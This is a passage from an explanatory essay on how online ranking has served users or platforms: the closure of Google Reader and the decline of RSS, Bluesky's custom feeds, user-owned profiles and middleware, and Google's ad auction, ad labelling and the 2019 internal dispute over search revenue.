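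Users could also follow one another and see what they shared, which helped them find things outside their own subscriptions. The team added comments on shared items in March 2009 after repeated requests, according to persistent.info's *Google Reader Social Retrospective* (2011), a timeline by one of Reader's engineers. At its peak Reader had more than 30 million users and a team of a dozen, according to 9to5Google's *An interesting look back at why Google Reader was killed* (2023), which summarises a history published by The Verge.

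Moving feeds to Google's server let Google see what each person subscribed to and read. Wetherell told the writer Om Malik that this knowledge of people's tastes had "clear monetary value". Google paid to run Reader and charged users nothing, so the service would stay open only as long as Google thought it worth running. Dave Winer, who designed OPML and wrote the RSS 2.0 specification, never used Reader. In remarks that Guay quotes, he said he did not trust that the interests of a company like Google were "so aligned with mine".

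Google's executives were used to products with hundreds of millions of users, and many of them thought Reader should be a feature of another product, such as Gmail. In early 2011 the company stopped all work on Reader except critical repairs, 9to5Google reports, and moved many of the Reader staff to Google+, its new social network. That October it removed Reader's features for following people, sharing items and commenting, and directed users to similar features on Google+.

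In announcements reproduced in *A final farewell*, Google told users "Your data belongs to you, after all" and let them export their subscriptions, shared items, likes, starred items and friends. Users could immediately use the subscriptions in any other feed reader, but a list of friends was much less useful unless those friends moved to the same service.

On 13 March 2013, Google announced that it would close Reader on 1 July. In *A second spring of cleaning*, Hölzle (2013) explained that usage had declined over the years, despite a loyal following, and that Google needed to focus on fewer products. The announcement included no usage figures. Within hours, more than 50,000 people had signed a petition to save Reader.

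Because subscriptions were portable, people could leave quickly. Feedly, a rival reader, gained 500,000 users in the week of the announcement and had gained a total of 3 million about two weeks later, according to Trusted Reviews' *Feedly reveals 3m new Google Reader users as it relaunches mobile apps*. It grew from 4 million users before the announcement to 12 million by the end of May, according to The Next Web's *Passing 12M users, Feedly launches cloud platform and Web version* (2013). Another 60,000 people joined NewsBlur, a smaller service.

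### Platforms and browsers drop RSS

While people were moving their subscriptions, some of the feeds they subscribed to were disappearing. Twitter stopped offering its posts as RSS feeds on 11 June 2013, three weeks before Reader closed. It told developers in *API v1 Retirement* (@episod, 2013) that programs would now have to use another format, JSON. In a statement quoted in The Drum's *API v1 for RSS, ATOM and XML on Twitter retires* (2013), Twitter explained that RSS and similar formats were "infrequently used". Facebook stopped offering RSS feeds for the public pages of businesses and organisations in June 2015, according to its developer changelog, *Version 2.3* (2015).

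Twitter and Facebook still let other software retrieve posts, but under rules the companies set and in formats that ordinary feed readers could not use. For most people, the simplest way to keep following a Twitter account or a Facebook page was to visit the platform, where the company controlled how posts were displayed and sold the advertising.

Apple had already removed RSS from its Safari browser and its Mail program in 2012. The Mac Observer's *Apple’s Safari 6 RSS Blunder* describes installing the update and finding that all the RSS items saved in Mail had vanished without warning. Firefox removed its RSS support more considerately in December 2018, saving each user's feeds to an OPML file on the desktop. Its developers said in *Firefox removes core product support for RSS/Atom feeds* that people used each of the two built-in feed features in only about 0.01% of sessions. That figure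 is probably a poor measure of RSS use as a whole, because one of the features could not track which articles a person had read, so anyone who relied on RSS had good reason to use a separate program.

### Whether the closure caused the decline

Forrester's *The Data Digest*, written in the week Google announced it would close Reader, reports that about 7% of online American adults used RSS at least weekly in 2008, and just over 4% did in 2012. Weekly use had therefore fallen by roughly two-fifths before the announcement, so the closure can't have started the decline.

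Even so, Google probably contributed to the declining usage that it cited in 2013. Forrester published weekly figures for only those two years, so they don't show how many people left before Google removed the sharing features in 2011 and how many left afterwards. The company was also discouraging interest in Reader by then. After the engineer behind persistent.info tweeted from Reader's account about a small repair, a marketing employee asked to approve all future tweets. The executive Vic Gundotra wanted to limit communication about Reader in case users thought Google was still actively working on it, according to persistent.info's *10th Anniversary of Google Reader Shutdown* (2023).

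People at the time mostly thought readers were leaving RSS for social networks. The same engineer remembers some influential users saying, from 2007 on, that they no longer needed RSS because they had Twitter, although far more people were then searching for Google Reader than for Twitter. By 2011, eWeek's *Google Reader Preparing for Google+ Integration* said fashionable technology users had dropped RSS readers for Twitter and Facebook. *Google closes book on Reader news story service* (2013), published the day Reader closed, also said users were increasingly turning to those two sites. These are impressions, and none comes from tracking the same people over time to see what replaced their feed readers.

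They also don't show that people left because they preferred a ranked feed. Facebook was ranking posts by 2009, but Twitter's feed was chronological throughout this period. Twitter saved users effort by letting them follow people who had already picked out interesting links. The engineer could not understand why anyone would replace Reader with a service that limited posts to 140 characters and did not record which ones a person had read. But people who thought of unread items as homework may have been relieved to have no unread count. Platforms later used ranking to choose more of what users saw.

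The closure itself probably did some damage to RSS. Guay notes that most early smartphone RSS apps used Reader to fetch their feeds, so they also needed a replacement. Feedly had gained 8 million users by the end of May, a little over a quarter of Reader's peak. Reader's other users may have chosen other readers, moved later, given up RSS, or stopped using Reader years before. Forrester's figures end too early to distinguish between these possibilities. They also count the people who used RSS without measuring how much those people relied on it, and Forrester acknowledged that the remaining 4% might be very avid readers.

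### Podcasts and newsletters

Podcasts still depend on RSS, though listeners may never see the name. An item in a feed can include an "enclosure", which gives the address, size and type of a media file. A podcast app is a feed reader that downloads the audio. Some apps, such as AntennaPod, also support OPML, so listeners can move their subscriptions to another app. Forrester's survey figures may have missed people who listen to podcasts every day without realizing that they use RSS.

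Like feeds, e-mail newsletters connect writers directly with subscribers. Guay, who was writing for the newsletter company Buttondown and so has an interest in the matter, argues that these connections last because no platform's algorithm comes between writer and subscriber. Subscribers still have to find newsletters and keep up with them, as they did with feeds.

### Choosing a ranking on Bluesky

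Bluesky's *custom feeds* reduce this work by letting users choose someone else's method of selecting posts. Bluesky introduced them in May 2023, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024). *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a custom feed for academic papers, explains that when a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to an outside server. The server replies with a ranked list of posts, which Bluesky displays. Users can keep several feeds in the app's menu and switch between them.

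Anyone can create a feed, and many are simple filters that collect every post containing a certain word or hashtag. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which draws on interviews with 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, describes more inventive ones. One shows only posts from accounts with few followers, which helps newcomers who would struggle in a ranking based on popularity. In another, any user can add a post by replying to it with a particular keyword.

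Bluesky had over 45 million users and more than 100,000 custom feeds by September 2026, but few of the feeds have a large audience. Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 of them in January 2026 and found that 49,069 had at least one like. The median among those was three likes. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000, and the most popular had 50,757.

The feeds had about 1.32 million likes in total. Even if each like came from a different account, 4% of the 33.2 million accounts in the study would have liked a feed. The share of people who use custom feeds could be higher, because people can read a feed without liking it, and Bluesky's public data does not include how many people view a feed or keep it in their menu.

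The missing data also makes it hard for creators to improve their feeds. Bluesky has more detailed information about what people do, which gives its own rankings an advantage. Most creators interviewed were unpaid hobbyists with limited technical skills, and some used filtering rules they did not fully understand. Creators also depended heavily on a few outside tools. One of them, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024, so its closure could cause the same kind of disruption as Reader's. Creators can move, though, and one had already switched from SkyFeed to a rival, Graze, for its community features.

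Somebody has to pay for the servers, and feed creators disagreed about whether to earn more than their costs. One popular news feed already carries advertisements, which gives its creator a reason to care about more than what readers want. Readers who think the advertising has affected the selection can switch to another feed and keep their account and followers.

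## Why user-owned profiles and personal agents lost to platforms

Someone who creates a feed on Bluesky learns little about what each reader likes. A user-owned profile could supply that information. People would keep one record of their tastes and let each site consult it, so even a new service could make decent recommendations on the first day. Companies and volunteers have been trying to build something like this since the mid-1990s.

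### From Firefly to Solid

Firefly, the company Maes founded with several students, gave each member a profile that worked on every site using its software. When Microsoft (1998) announced it was buying Firefly, it praised technology that let people control which personal details each website received. But websites paid for the software, and they wanted to know more about their customers. *Firefly Network*, a business-school case study by Brynjolfsson and Charlet (1998), questioned the revenue models of such businesses. Internet News' *Microsoft to Acquire Firefly* (1998) said Firefly had not always met expectations and cited reports of a price under $40 million.

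Microsoft wanted Firefly largely for its user-identity technology, according to Johnson, and built Microsoft Passport on it. The Firefly site closed in 1999. Passport turned the profile of tastes into a single login for many sites, which could also store a user's delivery address and credit card number. It never became the web's standard login, which Directions on Microsoft (2006) blamed on privacy concerns and a lack of interest from other sites.

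The consultants John Hagel and Marc Singer had a more ambitious plan for a company, which they called an *infomediary*, that would stand between consumers and sellers. Consumers would tell it what they wanted. It would pass on their preferences without their names, and use its clients' combined demand to bargain for better deals. American Banker's *Customer Data Could Become Banks' Best Asset* summarised their 1999 book as describing a $20 billion opportunity.

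In the 2005 blog post *Infomediaries*, Goldman looked up five companies that Wired News had listed in 1999 as entering the infomediary business. All five had apparently left it. The closest surviving services mostly referred customers to sellers. Autobytel, for example, sent a car buyer's details to interested dealers, who then e-mailed the buyer, sometimes relentlessly.

*Vendor relationship management*, a project that began in 2006, takes its name by reversing "customer relationship management", the software companies use to keep track of customers. Its main product so far is a standard nicknamed MyTerms. Under it, a person's software offers a website a privacy agreement from a list kept by a neutral organisation, and if the site accepts, both sides keep a matching record. Work on the standard started in 2017, and the engineering body IEEE (2026) published it in January. The project's original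 mission was to prove that free customers are worth more to companies than captive ones, and twenty years later ProjectVRM's *VRM Day* still lists this as a goal for the future.

Other projects concentrated on storage. A *personal data store* keeps someone's records in a place they control and lets other software read them with their permission. The best-known design is Solid, by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Solid users keep their files in a "pod", on their own computer or with a hosting company, and choose which parts each application can open, so two rival applications could edit the same shopping list.

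The Open Data Institute, which has looked after Solid since 2024, reports that a service in Flanders uses it to host the data of 6.5 million citizens. That is nearly everyone in the region, so the figure reflects a government's decision rather than individual choices. Hosting has been less reliable for people who chose pods themselves. EDM Association's *One copy of the truth* (2026) records a question put to Solid's developers in July by someone whose pod had vanished when its host shut down in 2020. The developers answered that the free pods of that time were experimental and that most hosted pods still are.

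They also confirmed that nothing technical stops a company from copying data it has permission to read, so users would have to rely on contracts and on records of what they shared. A pod only stores data, so someone still has to write the software that uses the data to rank things, and whoever writes it chooses the ranking objective.

### What pooled data adds

Collaborative filtering needs other people's ratings, which a profile stored in one user's pod does not contain. Suppose one person in 100 shares Ana's taste in novels, and one in 50 has read the novel she is considering. Then about one person in 5,000 fits both descriptions and can help predict what she will think of it.

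Suppose also that like-minded readers' ratings of a novel have a standard deviation of 1 star around the group's average, and that this average has a standard deviation of 1.5 stars across novels. A program that has only Ana's ratings, and no description of the novel, can at best predict her usual rating. Its typical error is √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.80 stars. With ratings of the novel from *n* like-minded readers, it can predict the average of those ratings, with a typical error of √(1 + 1/*n*) stars.

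| People in the pool | Like-minded readers of the novel | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 0 | 1.80 stars |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.41 stars |
| 50,000 | 10 | 1.05 stars |
| 500,000 | 100 | 1.005 stars |

The first 50,000 people reduce the error by three-quarters of a star, and the next 450,000 reduce it by less than a twentieth of a star. The error never falls below 1 star because like-minded people still disagree. So Ana is much better off in a pool than alone, but a pool of 50,000 is almost as good for her as one of 500,000. For a very obscure novel, the same gains would take a larger pool.

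Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, tested this with real data. They simulated some of a large company's users giving copies of their data to a small rival, and measured how much of the large company's improvement over a crude baseline the rival could match. On a set of 10 million film ratings, the rival matched 80% of that improvement with data from 20% of users, and 90% with data from 40%. On records from the image-sharing site Pinterest, it reached the same levels with data from 10% and 20% of users.

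These results apply only to users who brought their data; those who brought none got unpersonalised recommendations, however much data others had given. The film ratings also came from only 72,000 people, so a fifth of them is about 14,000. A fifth of YouTube's users would be hundreds of millions, though a rival might not need the same fraction of a much larger user base.

Evidence from a working service also shows diminishing returns to data. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) reports an experiment that ran for over 20 weeks on the homepage of a German news outlet. For some visits, an algorithm rather than a human editor chose the fourth story. The algorithm raised clicks on that slot by about 4% on average and by 18.5% for readers with 50 recorded visits, but it did worse than the editor for readers with little history. Further visits soon added little, and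 having more readers on the site helped only those whose tastes were close to the average.

A programming error then cut off new personal data for a week, and the algorithm fell behind the editor. Long histories reduced the decline but did not prevent it. This weakens the case for portable profiles of news readers, because a file exported once would go out of date in the same way, though tastes in novels presumably last longer.

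In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, Abdou (2026) trained ten recommenders on samples of 11 large datasets, from 100,000 interactions up to 100 million, and found no point at which accuracy stopped rising. The largest sample gave the best result in about three-quarters of cases. These results don't necessarily contradict the argument above, because accuracy can keep rising while each gain gets smaller. Abdou also created the smaller samples by shortening each user's history proportionally, so at least some of the improvement came from knowing more about each person, which a portable profile could supply.

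Pooling data from many users explains why isolated profiles lost to platforms, but it doesn't explain why one company had to own the pool, since GroupLens servers were already sharing ratings openly in 1994.

### Effort, payment and defaults

A user-owned profile also takes work to maintain. Most people would not write kill files or rate videos, and few would update a list of their interests every month. A platform updates its profile of them whenever they click. It also records which items they were shown but ignored, which an outside agent cannot see unless the platform shares that data or the agent monitors the screen.

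Platforms charged users nothing and sold advertising, so a personal agent with a monthly fee looked expensive. An agent that took money from sellers instead would be working for them as well as for the user. Goldman, who had advised companies of this kind, observed that clients at first wanted to protect their customers' privacy but "inevitably" looked for ways to make money from the information. Goldman also suspected that people cared less about privacy than they said, but was unsure which explanation was right.

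Defaults matter even when an alternative is free and one click away. MovieLens, a film site run by the University of Minnesota's GroupLens group, let users choose among several recommendation algorithms. In a study of the feature, Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues found that about a quarter of users tried switching. That is considerable interest for a site full of film enthusiasts, but the rest kept the algorithm they were given. Using a personal agent takes much more than a click, because the user has to find it, install it and trust it.

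### Closing the interfaces

Some agents did attract users, but the platforms then became an obstacle. An *application programming interface* (API) lets one company's software request data from another's. A platform that offers an API can set conditions on its use or withdraw it.

Power Ventures ran a website that showed a person's contacts and messages from several social networks on one page. Its users supplied their Facebook passwords, and Power used their accounts to send promotional invitations to their friends. In December 2008 Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that the users' permission might have been enough at first, but continuing after the letter broke the federal law against computer hacking.

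The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box. The friend's permission does not entitle that person to enter the bank after the bank has thrown them out. The comparison works well for the bank's control over its building, but it leaves users in an awkward position, because the bank can turn away an agent they appoint to collect their own property.

Twitter restricted independent apps in stages. From 2012, apps that reproduced its main features needed permission to grow beyond 100,000 users. In January 2023 it cut off the most popular of these apps without warning, then changed its rules to ban apps that substituted for its own. Several of the apps it cut off had shown posts in chronological order without Twitter's advertisements, so the company had a financial reason to remove them.

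### Better service or foreclosure

One view is that platforms won because they were better, and the timing supports this for the early ventures. Goldman found the infomediaries gone in January 2005, when Facebook was still a network for college students and Twitter did not exist, so neither could have shut them out. Platforms could also target recommendations effectively. Zielnicki and colleagues compared Netflix viewers who were recommended a title with average viewers who were not. Simply displaying the title explained 6.8% of the difference in how likely they were to watch it, while choosing people whom the recommendation would particularly influence explained 41.9%. Most of the remaining 51.3% or so reflected interest those viewers already had. An agent with one person's history and no access to the catalogue could not have matched that targeting.

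The opposing view is that platforms made the comparison unfair. Schneier on Security's *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency* (2025) argues that workable standards for sharing data and identity have existed for years, and that platforms resisted them because their dominance depended on controlling users' data. Bruce Schneier, who runs the blog, has worked for Inrupt, which Berners-Lee co-founded to sell Solid-based products. Part of the argument holds despite this connection, because a service's quality does not prove that it won fairly if that quality comes from records nobody else may use.

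Each explanation seems right for a different period. Firefly and the infomediaries failed mainly because few people wanted them enough to pay, and anyone else who paid would want influence. Power and the Twitter apps already had users when the platforms shut them out. Solid is harder to classify. Platforms couldn't stop people from opening pods, but they had little reason to put their records in them, and developers had little reason to write applications for empty pods.

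Platforms also had a legitimate reason to restrict access, which was to protect users' data. Facebook's early API let an app collect information about its users' friends. Around 270,000 people installed one such app, a personality quiz, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on as many as 87 million people. After the scandal broke in 2018, closing an API could protect both users and the platform's business.

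### Portability and middleware

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, gives people the right to receive, in a machine-readable format, the data they have provided to a company and to pass it to another company. European regulators count observed activity, such as a listening history, as provided data, but not what the company has inferred from it.

*Data portability* of this kind could help a newcomer. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that a small group can do more by giving its data to a competitor than by withholding it from a large company, because the competitor has less data and gains more from each addition. But a person has to request a file, wait for it and find a service that can read it, and by then a news profile may be out of date.

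The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to fix the delay. Since March 2024 it has required the largest platforms to give users, and any company a user authorises, free, continuous and real-time access to that user's data. This is much closer to what a personal agent needs. But the access covers only that user's data, so a newcomer still has to build its own pool of data one customer at a time.

*Middleware* would leave the data with the platform but move the ranking elsewhere. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2020 that users of a large platform should be able to choose an outside company to filter and order what they see. The platform would display the result, as Bluesky does with custom feeds.

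Privacy is harder to protect on Facebook than on Bluesky, where posts are public. If Ana picks an outside company to rank her feed, the company has to read posts that her friends meant only for people they know. Ana can agree to this, but her friends haven't. Most of Cambridge Analytica's data came from people who hadn't agreed to share it but whose friends had. Supporters of middleware suggest limiting it to public posts, or running the outside company's program on Ana's device or inside the platform, so that the company never receives the posts. The first option leaves out posts meant only for friends, which are the main reason some people use Facebook. The second protects Ana's friends better, but if the program runs inside the platform, the platform decides which data the program can read.

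Cost is the other main objection. Every middleware company would have to assess an enormous flow of posts in many languages, while the platform kept the advertising revenue. Platforms could be made to share that revenue, and middleware companies could divide the work among themselves. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) describes one way to divide it, in which many parties label web pages and a program on the user's side re-ranks search results using labels from organisations the user trusts. The program doesn't need the search engine's cooperation. Someone still has to produce the labels, however, and volunteers can be overstretched, as Bluesky's unpaid feed creators have been.

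### Profiles written in words

Large language models remove some of these obstacles. Ana could write, "I like slow detective stories, I'm tired of serial killers, and I'll forgive a weak plot for good dialogue." A model can compare that with a description of a new novel that nobody has rated. This still depends on pooled data, because the model learned about novels from text that huge numbers of people wrote, but Ana does not need access to anyone's ratings.

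A written profile is also easier to move between companies. The numbers that represented each viewer in Hu and colleagues' television model would have been useless to a company without the rest of the model. Any language model can read Ana's sentence, and Ana can read and correct it herself.

It is less clear how far this closes the gap with platforms. GenRec, Netflix's ranker based on a language model, needed far fewer labelled examples than the existing ranker, which suggests that such models depend less on pooled behaviour. But Netflix still trained it on members' histories, which one paragraph from Ana is unlikely to replace. People also describe themselves selectively. Ana may leave out the silly films she watches after work, which could be a flaw in the profile or what she intends.

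Creating a profile also takes less effort, because a model can draft it from ordinary conversation. Solid's developers hope this will finally fill users' pods with data. They argue in the EDM Association's record that a chatbot can use almost any kind of personal data and constantly produces more, so it is useful before other applications exist. Inrupt has a stake in this argument because it sells Charlie, a product built on the idea. ProjectVRM similarly imagines an agent that keeps a record of a customer's dealings with every seller, which no single seller can do.

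Filtering with a language model is also becoming affordable. Suppose Ana's agent reads 500 posts a day at 200 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), or 100,000 tokens in total. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that costs one cent a day. Piccardi and colleagues have already shown, with a browser extension for X, that a language model can reorder a platform's feed without the platform's help.

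But that extension worked only in a desktop browser, and only on posts that X had sent to it. Even a cheaper or more capable agent that can read Ana's profile has nothing to rank if the platform blocks its access. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity has revived this issue for shopping.

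## Web search: how paid placement grew

People tell a search engine what they want, so its ranking involves less guesswork than a social feed's, but it can still serve someone other than the user. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described Google when it was still a research project at Stanford University. In an appendix on advertising, Brin and Page wrote that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers."

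One of Google's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. It ranked highly because of PageRank, which scores a web page by the links it receives and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. Brin and Page thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would struggle to justify this result to its advertisers.

They also worried about influence that users could not see. Reports that the search engine OpenText had sold the top positions for particular searches had caused an uproar. A search company could instead slightly raise the scores of friendly businesses and lower those of their competitors, and hardly anyone would be able to tell.

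Brin and Page gave the example of a major search engine that did not return an airline's homepage to people who searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad for that search, and the search engine might have lost the ad if it had fixed the problem. This can happen without anyone tampering with the ranking, because a company that profits from a poor result has less reason to improve it. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm", and they turned Google into a company the same year.

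### Selling positions by the click

GoTo, which also opened in 1998, sold its rankings openly. Businesses bid for a search term, GoTo listed them in order of their bids, and each paid its bid whenever someone clicked its listing. GoTo displayed the bids beside the listings. It later changed its name to Overture and supplied listings to other search sites, whose visitors might not know that anyone had paid. A survey quoted in *Regulation of Paid Listings* (2004), a law journal article, found that only 39% of internet users had heard of the practice.

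A *paid placement* is a position that an advertiser has bought. In 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about paid placement at seven companies, including Microsoft and AOL Time Warner. In its reply (FTC 2002), the agency took no formal action against the companies, but it asked search engines for "clear and conspicuous" disclosure and warned that they could face legal action, according to ClickZ's *FTC Warns Sites on Paid Listings*.

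Google was not one of the seven. It began selling text ads in 2000 and kept them separate from its *organic results*, whose positions nobody had paid for. At first it charged for every thousand times an ad appeared. In 2002 it switched to an auction for clicks, which improved on GoTo's in two ways.

### How the auction works

On GoTo, an advertiser that bid $2 when the next bid was $1 was paying 99 cents more per click than it needed to stay ahead. It would lower its bid to $1.01, the rival would raise its bid to $1.02, and the two would keep outbidding each other until one gave up and the cycle began again. GoTo also gave first place to the highest bidder even if nobody wanted to click on its ad.

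In Google's auction, each advertiser names the most it will pay for a click. Google gives each ad a quality score, which originally depended on how often people clicked on it and later took in other things, such as the page the ad led to. Google then multiplies the two numbers and ranks the ads by the result:

rank score = bid × quality

Each advertiser pays the lowest price per click that would keep its position:

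price = (rank score of the next ad down) / (own quality)

Suppose three travel insurers want their ads to appear for the same search. In this invented example, quality is the number of clicks Google expects for every 100 people shown the ad, and an ad needs a rank score of at least 3 to appear.

| Insurer | Bid | Quality | Rank score | Position | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $2.50 | 6 | 15 | 1 | 10/6 = $1.67 |
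| Cedar | $2.00 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 8/5 = $1.60 |
| Alder | $4.00 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3/2 = $1.50 |

Alder bids the most but comes last because few people click on its ad. Birch has no reason to lower its bid by a few cents, since its price depends on Cedar's score.

Including quality helps users by pushing down ads that don't interest them. It also helps Google, because an ad earns nothing unless someone clicks. With quality measured as it is here, the rank score is the amount an advertiser offers for every 100 showings, so the auction ranks ads by predicted revenue. The auction also relies on implicit feedback, and a click from someone who mistook the ad for an organic result counts as much as any other.

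Google can also change prices without anybody changing a bid. Suppose it raises Cedar's quality score from 5 to 7. The order stays the same, but Cedar's rank score is now 14, so Birch pays 14/6, or $2.33, 40% more than before. Cedar's own price falls to $1.14. If people click as often as before, Google's income from 100 showings rises from $21.00 to $22.71.

### What the court found about ad prices

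Google made broadly similar adjustments, which became evidence in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case that went to trial in 2023. Jerry Dischler, who ran the company's ads business, testified that changes to the auction had raised prices by about 5% for a typical advertiser and perhaps 10% for some searches. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement* quotes the phrase "Rank ads sub-optimally in exchange for more revenue", which refers to the order of the ads and is not evidence about organic results.

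In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany it. He found that Google could raise the price of those ads without meaningful constraint from competitors. Google argued that its ads had improved and advertisers were getting more for their money, but Mehta did not accept that this explained the price increases. He found no monopoly in search advertising as a whole, where Google competes with companies such as Amazon.

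Advertisers pay these prices, so the findings don't directly show that searchers were worse off. The remedy was also aimed at advertisers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

### Whether ads take up more space

People who complain that advertising has taken over Google may mean that there are more ads, that the ads are harder to recognise, or that money affects the organic results. The evidence differs for each claim.

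Complaints about the number of ads go back to at least 2007, when Battelle, in *For What It's Worth*, reread Brin and Page's appendix partly because of the "increasing creep in the number of ads" on Google. In 2016 Google removed the column of ads to the right of its desktop results and raised the maximum number of text ads above the organic results from three to four. A page could then have fewer ads in total but more above the first organic result.

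Paid placement matters most on a phone, where a few ads can fill the screen. In the internal email thread *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019), Nick Fox, a search executive who had previously worked on ads, wrote that the ads team's way of working had produced both rapidly growing revenue and "2.5 screens of ads" on some phone searches.

Fox was probably describing searches by people looking to buy something. Google said in 2020 that about 80% of searches had no ads at the top and fewer than 5% had four text ads there. Both accounts can be right, because ads are concentrated where they are most valuable. Google still promises no more than four text ads in a group, but this does not limit their height or cover the separate product ads. The company has also started putting ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. Ads have clearly gained space above the organic results on commercial searches,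 but how much the average search has changed is much less clear.

### Whether labels became fainter

The change in labels is easier to document. Most of this history comes from Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results*.

| Year | How Google marked text ads above the results |
|---|---|
| Before 2007 | Blue background |
| 2007 | Yellow background |
| 2010 | Violet background, until yellow returned in 2011 |
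| 2013 | Paler yellow, then no background and a small yellow "Ad" label |
| 2016 | Green label, matching the web addresses on the page |
| 2017 | Green letters with a thin green border |
| 2019 | Black "Ad" with no border, on phones |
| 2022 | Bold black "Sponsored" on its own line |
| 2025 | One larger "Sponsored results" heading for the whole group |

Some of Google's changes made accidental clicks on ads less likely. Google (2007) announced that only a click on an ad's top line would take people to the advertiser, whereas previously a click anywhere in the coloured box had done so. But between 2013 and 2019 the company removed the background, contrasting colour and border that had marked ads.

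Regulators had asked for ads to be marked more clearly. In June 2013 the FTC wrote to search companies about "a decline in compliance" with its 2002 guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* (2013). The letter cited a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognise the top ads as distinct from the other results and thought the ads' background was white. Google removed the shading altogether within months, though its rules for other websites that carry its search ads suggest background shading as a way to set the ads apart.

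Google said it simplified the page to make it easier to read. It told Search Engine Land that it wanted fewer colours and patterns, and that more than two-thirds of users in tests of the 2019 design found results quicker to scan. MarTech's *Green is in, yellow is out in Google text ad labels* reports that Google also said it had adopted the green label after positive feedback from users and advertisers. That may all be true, but users who scan results faster don't necessarily know which ones are ads.

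In *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014*, Edelman (2014) argued that removing the colours confused people and increased clicks on ads, with no public benefit. Edelman has worked for Microsoft, Google's rival in search, but he had experimental evidence that labels matter. In 2012 he and Duncan Gilchrist randomly varied the labels that people saw in search results. Those who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on about a quarter fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored link" or "Ad". The effect was largest among people with little education or online experience.

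Many people had trouble telling ads from other results even with the older designs. In a 2005 survey by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, 38% of search users knew that some results were paid, and only about one in six said they could always tell which. Ten years later, the British regulator Ofcom showed children aged 12 to 15 a page of Google results, and only 31% identified the ads, although these had an orange "Ad" label. Both studies show that confusion is common, but because they asked different groups different questions, they can't be used to measure how much of it Google's redesigns caused.

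In January 2020, Google brought the plain black ad label to desktop computers and put small site icons beside organic results, which made ads and organic results look much alike. After a broad backlash, Google backtracked almost immediately, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label*. The 2025 heading is a more substantial improvement because it stays visible as people scroll and comes with a button that collapses the text ads.

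### Whether payment changed the organic results

The claim that money affects organic ranking has the weakest direct evidence. It rests mainly on a dispute inside Google in early 2019, when people were making fewer searches than the company had forecast.

On 5 February, Dischler declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue. He blamed slow growth in searches, late launches of new ad features, and weak demand from some types of advertiser. In *CONFIDENTIAL*, Fisher (2019) forwarded the announcement to Ben Gomes, the head of search. Google reassigned engineers from search and its Chrome browser to find out why growth had slowed, and the emergency lasted seven weeks, according to *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*.

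The search team was already resisting a company goal of increasing commercial searches by 2% that year. Shashi Thakur, one of its managers, compared search to a shopping mall. His team wanted people to come back often and find what they needed quickly, which could mean fewer searches on each visit. Fox compared search to a factory. The ads team was responsible for the price of each item and thought the search team was doing too little to increase the number sold.

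Both men had identified the problem in the airline example. If a search engine answers a question on the first try, it loses the second search and the ads that would have come with it. Thakur expected satisfied users to search more in the long run, but the ads team had a quarterly target. Gomes wrote that search was "getting too close to the money", and that his team should help investigate lost searches but not lost revenue. The numerical target disappeared from the published company goals because a colleague feared that it would leak and raise investors' expectations.

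A Google spokesman told Bloomberg that neither the company's ads systems nor the ads shown for a search affect the organic results (*Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, The Star, 2023). The technology writer Ed Zitron later argued that revenue pressure had made those results worse, and linked the decline to a March 2019 ranking update. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google called this "baseless speculation". Zitron replied in *In Response To Google* that the emails show the ads and finance divisions influencing search, whether or not the ads software affects the ranking.

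The emails support Zitron's narrower point about influence, but they do not show an advertiser buying a better organic position or an engineer making results worse to get more searches. The European Commission did find that Google had demoted rival shopping services, but no advertiser had paid it to do so. According to Mehta's ruling, Google studied in 2020 what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. That doesn't mean Google acted on the study, but a company in that position has little financial reason to keep improving its results.

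The clearest case of revenue affecting a ranking came from Chrome. In *Important SQV Update*, sent in May, Dischler (2019) asked the browser's managers for more searches to help "make the quarter" and whether there were "other ranking tweaks" they could release quickly. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads, Search and Chrome bosses discussed to boost ad revenue* treats the exchange as evidence against Google's denials about search. But the ranking experiments the Chrome team had described were in the browser's address bar, where Chrome suggests both web pages and searches as a person types. The team planned to show more search suggestions there and move them towards the top.

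Dischler also wanted Chrome to consider undoing a redesign of the address bar that had reduced the number of searches. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, objected that everyone agreed undoing it would be worse for users. He offered the new search suggestions as an alternative but conceded that, if his team had known how much the redesign would reduce searches, it would probably have held it back until other changes could make up the loss.

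## Google Shopping and Amazon: platforms that favour their own offers

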